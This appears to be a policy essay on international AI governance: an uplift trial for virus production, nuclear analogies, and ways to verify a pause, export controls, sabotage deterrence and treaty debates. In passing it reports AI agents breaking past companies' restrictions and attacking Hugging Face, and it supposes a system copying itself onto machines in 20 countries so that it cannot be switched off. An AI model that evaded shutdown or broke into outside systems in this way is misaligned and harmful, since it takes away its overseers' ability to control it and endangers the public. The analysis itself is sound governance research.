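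The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The trial found no benefit from AI on this measure, but it could not rule one out. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 percent, the rate with it could be from about 1.6 to 17 percent.

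The interval is so wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 69 percent grew cells successfully, against 55 percent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people got through with AI than without it. The researchers combined the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

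If AI made 1.4 times as many people able to attack, and nothing else changed, there would be about 1.4 times as many attacks. That increase would matter, but it would hardly change who has to cooperate to prevent attacks. A hundredfold increase in the number of people able to attack would change who has to cooperate, because policing that now seems adequate would fail.

The trial may overstate the danger because participants got a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find, and never had to join the tasks into one project. It may also understate the danger because participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, 40 percent of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, and the models have since improved. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

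AI as capable as the models the participants used is no longer confined to a few companies. By April 2026 an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial. The comparison is loose because the index measures general capability rather than help with biology. Even so, the leading developers probably can no longer keep this level of help from anyone by refusing to provide it. Fortunately, the help seems to have been modest.

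### AI safety as a public good

In 2016 AI Impacts applied Barrett's classification of public goods, which also covers asteroids and epidemics, to the development of "friendly AI", a safe superintelligence that benefits everyone. It classed the technical problem of making such a system safe as a single best effort. Preventing any country from keeping the benefits for itself and avoiding a race would both require mutual restraint. These two problems looked much harder, and AI Impacts expected a serious attempt at the technical problem only if there was no race.

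One laboratory can find a way to make AI safe, just as one country can deflect an asteroid, so discovery is a best-shot task. But deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, while a safety method protects people only from the systems whose developers use it. Getting every developer to adopt the method is therefore closer to a weakest-link task. Adoption is easy if the method is free and improves products. If it slows a model down or uses more computing power, as OpenAI's monitoring does, each developer has a reason to leave it out.

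AI Impacts also assumed that governments would lead the development of superintelligence, but so far companies have led AI development. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Having companies in the lead makes racing easier to control in one way, because a government can compel its own companies to slow down but not another government. It also means that a company could gain excessive power, which a scheme built around states does not address.

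Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a study by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, Oxford and other institutions, sort the work of making AI safe into three kinds:

- Aggregate effort: shared standards for testing AI, which need broad participation because developers could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules.
- Weakest link: basic monitoring and safety skills in every country that develops or uses AI, since an unsafe system anywhere could harm people elsewhere.
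- Best shot: technical breakthroughs, such as ways to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, which others could then adopt.

They advise against governments spending time negotiating a treaty about a precaution that a single company can take effectively, and against concentrating on individual firms when a precaution works only if countries coordinate.

The study also identifies two problems with calling AI safety a global public good. First, it can make responsibility vague. A handful of developers and states create most of the risk, and they may find it easier to avoid blame if safety is everyone's job. Second, safety research can make AI more powerful. A tool for understanding how a model works may help its makers find dangerous behaviour, but it may also help them build a stronger model, so a government that fears its rivals may refuse to share it. Some safety work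 carries less of this risk, including incident reporting, access controls and ways to shut a system down.

Blomquist and colleagues think that national rules could come first and international ones later. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island led to better safety rules in the United States before it contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in a similar way. This order seems sensible for AI failures small enough to learn from. It is much less reassuring for an engineered pandemic or a system that nobody can switch off, because the first accident might be too large to learn from.

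Excessive power fits the theory of public goods least well. If a system's owner wants to dominate other people, making the system perfectly obedient would leave those people worse off, so safety in the sense of doing what the owner wants would not benefit everyone, as a public good should.

### What nuclear weapons can teach about AI

Comparisons with nuclear weapons are even more common. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, grew out of scientific breakthroughs and could cause vast harm. But AI is largely software, changes quickly and comes mainly from private companies. Governments also disagree about its dangers far more than they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

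The comparison between chips and uranium matters most for the level of control, because it is the main reason to think that a small group of suppliers could restrain AI. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whom Hatz discusses, note limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. The release of a trained model also has no nuclear equivalent. A thief who steals a bomb still needs more fissile material to make another, but someone who copies a model can make unlimited further copies and needs far fewer chips to run one than its developer needed to train it.

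Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, whereas the same AI system could help design a medicine or a nerve agent. The nuclear line is less clear than they suggest. They say that separating plutonium from spent fuel has no peaceful purpose, but Japan does it to make reactor fuel. Still, an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas nobody can tell from examining a general-purpose model whether its next user means harm.

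Like Vaynman and Volpe, they conclude that governments should limit what states do with AI instead of trying to stop its spread. In 2015, for example, the United States and China promised not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the ability. Such rules might restrain states that care about their reputation and fear retaliation, but they would do little to stop a lone attacker or to prevent a developer from accidentally losing control of a system.

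Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it gives people a precise vocabulary, makes bold proposals easier to discuss and shows what is likely to fail. For example, Ord (2022) points to the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project as a warning to AI developers who plan to leave safety research until they have almost built a powerful system. He expects the developers' ideas to leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, so rivals would be close behind and little time would remain for safety research.

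Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers see an advantage in holding back together. They draw this lesson from nuclear diplomacy. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The superpowers later supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, even a small group of leading states may be unable to control racing while one of them expects to win.

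AI Impacts was more hopeful about the taboo against using nuclear weapons, and thought states might adopt a similar one for superintelligence. The nuclear taboo grew partly from a shared understanding of what a nuclear war would do, but a taboo on AI would have to develop without a disaster like Hiroshima to show people the danger.

### Controlling things and controlling agents

All these comparisons may miss a more basic question, which is whether the technology can itself act as an agent. Bess (2022), in *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents*, a chapter of *Planet in Peril*, argues that AI with human-like general ability would be much harder to control than today's narrow systems because it would act as one. Unlike a warhead, which stays in its bunker until somebody moves it, an AI agent can make plans, choose its next step and respond to attempts to stop it. Controlling advanced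 AI therefore means restraining not only the people who have it, as with nuclear weapons, but also the AI itself.

AI contrasts most sharply with nuclear weapons, which are passive. A pathogen spreads and evolves on its own, but it cannot recognise a quarantine and look for a way around it. Bess expected machines that could recognise restrictions and look for ways around them over the coming decades. AI agents had already got past the restrictions of several companies by the summer of 2026, so part of the problem has arrived sooner than he expected.

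Bess favours a solution that Stuart Russell calls "humble AI". The machine would have a single broad aim, to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, but it would never be certain what those preferences were. Suppose it estimates that an action has an 80 percent chance of helping people by 10 units and a 20 percent chance of harming them by 20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If it asks first, and people reliably veto the action when it would be harmful, the expected value is 8 (0.8 × 10). The machine therefore gains by letting people stop it, but it would gain nothing by asking if it were certain the action was good.

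Russell's argument depends on people knowing what is good for them and noticing a harmful plan in time. It also leaves open whose preferences count. A machine built to his design that served only its owner might be safe from accidents and still help that owner dominate everyone else. Even if the design works, every developer of advanced AI would have to choose it over designs that need permission less often and get more done.

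Because an AI is an agent, the level at which people can control it may also change after something goes wrong. While a system runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off without anyone's help. If it copied itself onto machines in 20 countries, the owners of all those machines would have to find and delete it, and it might spread again from a single surviving copy.

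## AI agreements between governments, and what a worldwide one would have to verify

If an AI system escaped onto machines in 20 countries, no international body could order the machines' owners to delete it. So far, governments have mostly regulated the developers and chipmakers within their reach. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI's dangers, but neither has agreed to slow down.

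### Rules for developers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe must comply. But the act mainly covers models that reach the European market, so the Commission has little power over a model that a foreign company uses only for its own research.

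Illinois has a law on audits of frontier developers, but Congress has passed nothing comparable. Instead, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public.

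The federal government can act quickly when it wants to. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and had taken it offline by Friday. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* explains that the Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter under export-control law, restricting access by foreigners, including those living in the United States. A report that users could get around the model's safeguards had apparently alarmed officials. The case shows that Washington already has the power to stop a model, but it used that power without publishing a standard that other developers could follow.

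Amodei's proposed legislation of 30 November would create such a standard. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists its five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a rule tying the pace of development to safety. InfoCom adds that developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models. If a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match, the law could block its training or use. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for any damage they caused.

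This goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic had shown lawmakers in October. That draft would have let the government block a release only if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Because the risk had to be imminent, the draft might never have applied to a system slowly escaping its developer's control.

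Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could be forcibly dissolved, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that the bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

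The ban would be difficult to apply because it depends on what an AI can do. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill defines superintelligence as any AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when they might already have committed the crime. The pause would partly solve this problem, because no one could train the most advanced systems until the department had decided how to review them.

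Neither proposal is likely to become law soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the ban long odds in the Republican Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have called for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Amodei's ideas have also had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

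### Export controls on chips

An American law could restrain American companies, but not Chinese ones. The United States' main tool against Chinese companies is the supply of advanced chips, which it has restricted since 2022. In 2023 it stopped them from ordering high-end Nvidia chips through foreign affiliates. Many then rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the United States announced that data centres would need a licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese clients, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

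The United States still licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 chips, so the combined measures are not quite the short-term "total lockdown" that Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, described to the news agency AFP. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on chips of its own design, much as countries that could not buy nuclear technology tried to make their own.

The National reports that Amodei backs three bills to tighten export controls on chips: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. He argues that a longer lead over China would give American companies time to develop their models more carefully. However, export controls affect only who can get chips. They don't stop a company that already has plenty of chips from training a dangerous model, and they don't require the leader to use the extra time well.

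### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September, the US published a fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

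Both governments have committed in writing to talks, and the American account adds a promise to set up a warning system. Neither document limits what anyone may build. A warning could still be valuable if an AI system in one country accidentally attacked computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise mistake the accident for an act of war.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also warned against illusions, since the two countries' interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He gave the speech before the next summit, and it described what one government hoped to do.

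That summit took place in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, alongside a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. When President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their published accounts. The agreement Bessent described would be much broader, but without a text nobody can tell which decisions it covers or whether the Chinese government understood it the same way.

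Neither government has accepted a limit on the pace of development, and Nautilus reports that both have refused to slow AI through regulation. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi had already dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic.

The dialogue could still prepare for a limit that neither side now wants. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and develop ways to check compliance. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to coordinate the pace of AI development internationally. Inspection methods take years to develop, so governments that waited for the political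 will to use them would probably be too late.

### What a worldwide limit would have to detect

Anthropic has said that compliance with an AI pause would be hard to verify. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," the company wrote in a post quoted by the Los Angeles Times in *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). It added that the inputs to training are general-purpose and that whoever secretly continued during a pause could take the lead.

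Most proposals therefore combine several checks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which the United States and China declare their compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research becomes transparent. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit training compute, track chips, check how their owners use them and restrict research.

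Counting chips would work much like nuclear accounting, with inspectors comparing the number made with the number retired or found. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. If there were 20 million advanced chips in the world and inspectors lost track of only 0.5 percent of them, the missing 100,000 would be roughly enough to train another Astra. Fithian is fairly optimistic about the count because the chips are expensive and their owners report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions, although a government that wanted to hide chips could also hide the paperwork.

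*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts checks by whether they establish where a chip is, who is using it or what it is doing. Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls, and they think these could later help to monitor an international agreement. For example, a server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. This can confirm that a chip is not on another continent, but it can't show which building the chip is in.

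Large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines, and the electricity company knows about the load. Someone trying to hide the chips could spread them over many smaller sites, but the sites would then have to exchange large amounts of data over long distances, which slows training and leaves its own traces.

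An inspector can't tell just from finding a data centre whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one (inference). *The Closing Window* (2026) says that monitoring should ideally distinguish the two without being too invasive, and still allow small or clearly safe training runs. Someone might find a way to deceive the monitors, and even the suspicion that a rival could do so might ruin an agreement. States could then give each other access to everything their chips were running, but this raises the same problem as letting a rival into a military base. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off, which inspectors could easily verify, but they would lose the income from AI services as well as the research.

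A limit on compute also becomes out of date as training methods improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing common limits partly on what a model can do. One of his proposed measures is perplexity, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports. If a model gives the correct next words a typical probability of p,

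perplexity = 1 ÷ p

A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better predictions lower the perplexity, so developers would promise not to go below a certain figure until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limit would cover a powerful model even if it had cost little to train. But an inspector would first have to know that the model existed, and perplexity is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

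Research is the hardest activity to monitor, because a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads or a short computer program. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to put American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies. They could walk around the offices and read, but not alter, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. This might well be enough to verify a ban on letting AI systems do research by themselves, at least in the companies inspectors knew about, but it would not reveal an undeclared government laboratory. It would also show each country its rival's best ideas.

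Each of these checks can also weaken with time, even if everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that compute may keep growing while development is paused, so a cheat could reach the frozen frontier sooner. The time a secret training run takes is roughly

months = chip-months needed ÷ (chips owned × share diverted)

Suppose a run needs 600,000 chip-months, and a state that owns 2 million chips secretly diverts 5 percent of them. The run will take six months. If the state's stock doubles every year, then after two years of the pause the same 5 percent will finish the run in six weeks. A rival that needs three months to notice and respond could have acted in time at first, but would then be too late. The paper concludes that cheaper monitoring and faster responses could extend an agreement. Limiting chip production would address the cause more directly.

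Some training runs will always be too small to catch. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 paper introduced in the forum post *Is a pause enforceable new paper out*, considers whether every policy has a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce the policy. If so, a treaty's usefulness depends on whether dangerous models continue to require training runs above that size for long enough.

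### Chips that can run AI but not train it

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed enforcing a pause through chip design. During training, a model makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts them all. During inference the parameters stay fixed. According to Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, an inference-only chip would run existing models efficiently but restrict some of the operations needed for training. Chipmakers could also design it to run only models that had passed a safety test.

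The plan begins with an agreement between the United States and China, and preferably other states, to stop producing chips that can train frontier models. Factories would make inference-only chips instead. Governments would meanwhile register the existing training chips and check that their owners used them only for inference. As the new chips became plentiful, the old ones would go out of service. In *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, three of the researchers suggest that some training chips could remain in "scientific preserves", where an international body would supervise openly declared research.

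People could keep using existing AI during the pause, which makes it much cheaper than switching everything off. Chips with one model permanently built into their circuits already exist, but few companies want them while a better model comes out every few months. A pause might make it more attractive to produce them with an approved model. Holliday imagines the pause lasting about ten years. The op-ed says it could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

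Enforcement would rely on the chip supply chain, which is concentrated in a few companies and countries. Chip production depends on ASML's chip-printing machines, on the single German company that makes the mirrors for those machines, and on the few countries that refine rare earths. China refines most of the rare earths, so it would also control a bottleneck and would not have to rely entirely on Western governments to keep their word.

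Fithian argues that cheating at the necessary scale would be very hard, because a government would have to pretend for months that a vast number of chips was doing something else. He also says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. If that is right, a secret training run would be easier for the United States than for China, so Beijing might need more convincing than Washington.

The first few years look like the weakest part of the plan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. Until then, the agreement would depend entirely on using tools that Fithian admits are still in development to monitor chips that can train. The paper also says that owners could probably convert some of today's inference chips to training without much effort, and that someone had already used Amazon's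 Inferentia chip this way. Future inference chips would have to be designed to train badly, even when engineers try to get around the restriction.

Inference can also make AI more capable without a larger model. Somala explains in *Ban the H20* that reasoning models do better when they use more computing power on an answer, and that their answers can serve as training data for stronger models. A country that cheats could therefore do much of the work of developing a stronger model on legal inference chips and use a smaller number of hidden training chips for the rest. AI systems that do research also run on inference, so a country could use them to keep looking for better training methods throughout the pause.

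Better methods could defeat the plan by its own arithmetic. Suppose that training a model like Astra takes 100,000 chips today, and that the number needed for the same result falls by a factor of r each year:

chips needed after ten years = 100,000 ÷ r¹⁰

The cheat will need about 1,700 chips if r is 1.5, about 100 if it is 2, and fewer than two if it is 3. Progress would presumably be slower during a pause, since testing ideas requires training chips. But even modest gains would matter over ten years, so the treaty would have to restrict research too, become stricter over time, or end earlier. Matching Astra is less dangerous than far surpassing it, which the researchers think would require hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

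The plan could also fail for political reasons. The researchers mention incomplete registers, poorly monitored factories, leaders who lose patience, and developers who gain monopolies because nobody else is allowed to train a competing model. Those monopolies would replace a race with an excessive concentration of power unless regulators controlled prices and access.

Holliday thinks the hardest part may be finding governments willing to pause. The plan assumes that the United States and China each want to pause if they can verify that the other is pausing, but neither currently says so. He suggests that the United States could pause alone for a while to interest China. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to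 catch up if the leader stopped. The United States might therefore have about a year to persuade China before losing its lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that cannot agree on a pause might still stop one another by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe such a scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy*, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They regard a moratorium as unrealistic because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be ineffective.

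Hendrycks and colleagues start with a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't, so the threatened state has good reason to disable the project first. The rival knows this, and so has less reason to begin. They think the great powers are already in this situation, whether or not those governments recognise it, and that the resulting stalemate could postpone superintelligence without a long negotiation.

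The threatened state could begin with spying, move on to covert sabotage and then open cyberattacks, and finally consider bombing data centres or power plants. To keep the conflict from going that far, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce in advance which actions would provoke which response, improve their cyberattacks so they don't need to use missiles, and build data centres away from cities. They also doubt that anyone could protect a large project from attack. Building it underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary data centre, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal employees.

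Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can retaliate afterwards. AI deterrence would require a state to act before its rival succeeded. Progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and the same data centre may both serve ordinary customers and train a dangerous model. A government that feared missing the right moment would be tempted to attack too early. One that mistook an ordinary breakdown for sabotage might retaliate against an innocent country. Since the most likely opponents both have nuclear weapons, either mistake could start the kind of war that the threats were meant to prevent.

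The threats also have to be reliable. If a state has a 70 percent chance of noticing a secret project in time and an 80 percent chance of disabling it once noticed, its chance of stopping the project is only 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8). A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting supremacy might accept those odds. States would have to respond faster as AI took over research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a tenfold speed-up could fit ten years of progress into one, which would leave spies and officials very little time to agree on what was happening.

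Iran's nuclear programme provides some evidence about sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges there around 2010, as a model for covert action. The worm delayed Iran's enrichment but did not end it. The bombing of 2025 and 2026 did far more damage, but afterwards inspectors could no longer say where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. Sabotage can therefore end the access that other countries rely on to judge whether more sabotage is necessary. The loss could be worse with AI, because a model copied elsewhere and the knowledge of how to train it would survive the destruction of a data centre.

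The scheme's one advantage over a treaty is that it doesn't depend on a rival's promises. Hendrycks and colleagues also see it as a way to obtain inspections, because a state that wants to avoid an attack has a reason to show that its data centres are harmless. The threat of sabotage might work best as a punishment for breaking limits both sides had already agreed to. Without such an agreement, each government decides for itself what counts as a dangerous project.

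### The dispute over a treaty

Supporters of a ban think that neither threats nor gradual regulation will be enough. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote with several others, proposes that states forbid the development of superintelligence for 20 years and build international institutions in the meantime. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama also favours a ban. The strongest reason for one is that a loss of control might be irreversible, so governments could not tighten the rules after learning from the first accident. A ban would also be simpler to check than a limit on the pace of development, because if nobody may train a model above a certain size, finding such a training run is enough to prove a violation.

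Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, has argued that it is far too early to regulate research on systems nobody knows how to design, and he does not believe that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would have serious drawbacks and prevent nothing. But AI agents have already broken into outside companies without reaching human-level intelligence in every field, so his argument counts more against such a ban than against controls on existing systems.

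*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that an international authority over computing would be unworkable and might create serious dangers of its own. It recommends more flexible forms of cooperation. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports his concern that states would evade control. The danger from the authority itself depends on what it would monitor, since counting chips in a few hundred large data centres intrudes on far fewer people than watching everyone's computer.

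Some sceptics point out that earlier warnings have not come true. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that three years after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training, humans are still around and American unemployment is only 4.3 percent. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but it is little evidence about systems much more capable than today's. The article also appeared in June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

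Amodei takes a position between the two sides. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that in his November essay he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said he was convinced of the need to slow down. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it and believes developers can make it safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed that.

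He has also ranked the international agreements he thinks possible, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The most feasible would forbid a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, though he thinks each country would give up relatively little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He calls the more ambitious agreements unlikely. In response, *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the missile inspections of 1987, which the superpowers had also once considered unacceptable.

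Amodei's domestic speed limit shows what slowing down might mean in practice. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build a more capable one, and compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, as Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports. If each generation of models helps to build the next and nobody can skip the wait,

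generations per year ≤ 365 ÷ waiting days

A 60-day wait between generations would allow at most six a year, and a 90-day wait at most four, however fast the AI worked. If a generation would otherwise take 120 days, the wait slows progress by a third or somewhat more. If AI cuts that to 30 days, the wait slows progress by two-thirds to three-quarters. The rule therefore slows progress most when research is fastest, but it limits only the number of generations, not how much each one improves on the last.

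Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that these waits were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer lag of nine months for models used in research. Two of its researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also object to approving models one at a time, because nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, which needs tests good enough to show when safety has caught up. Governments would rely less on such tests during a ban, but would need them to decide when to lift it.

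His plan also asks China to accept limits on self-improvement while the United States cuts off China's chip supply. The export controls may lengthen the American lead and so make it safer to slow down, but they also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. If China succeeds, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to restrict the world's supply of training chips alone, and a later agreement will need China's help to monitor the new factories.
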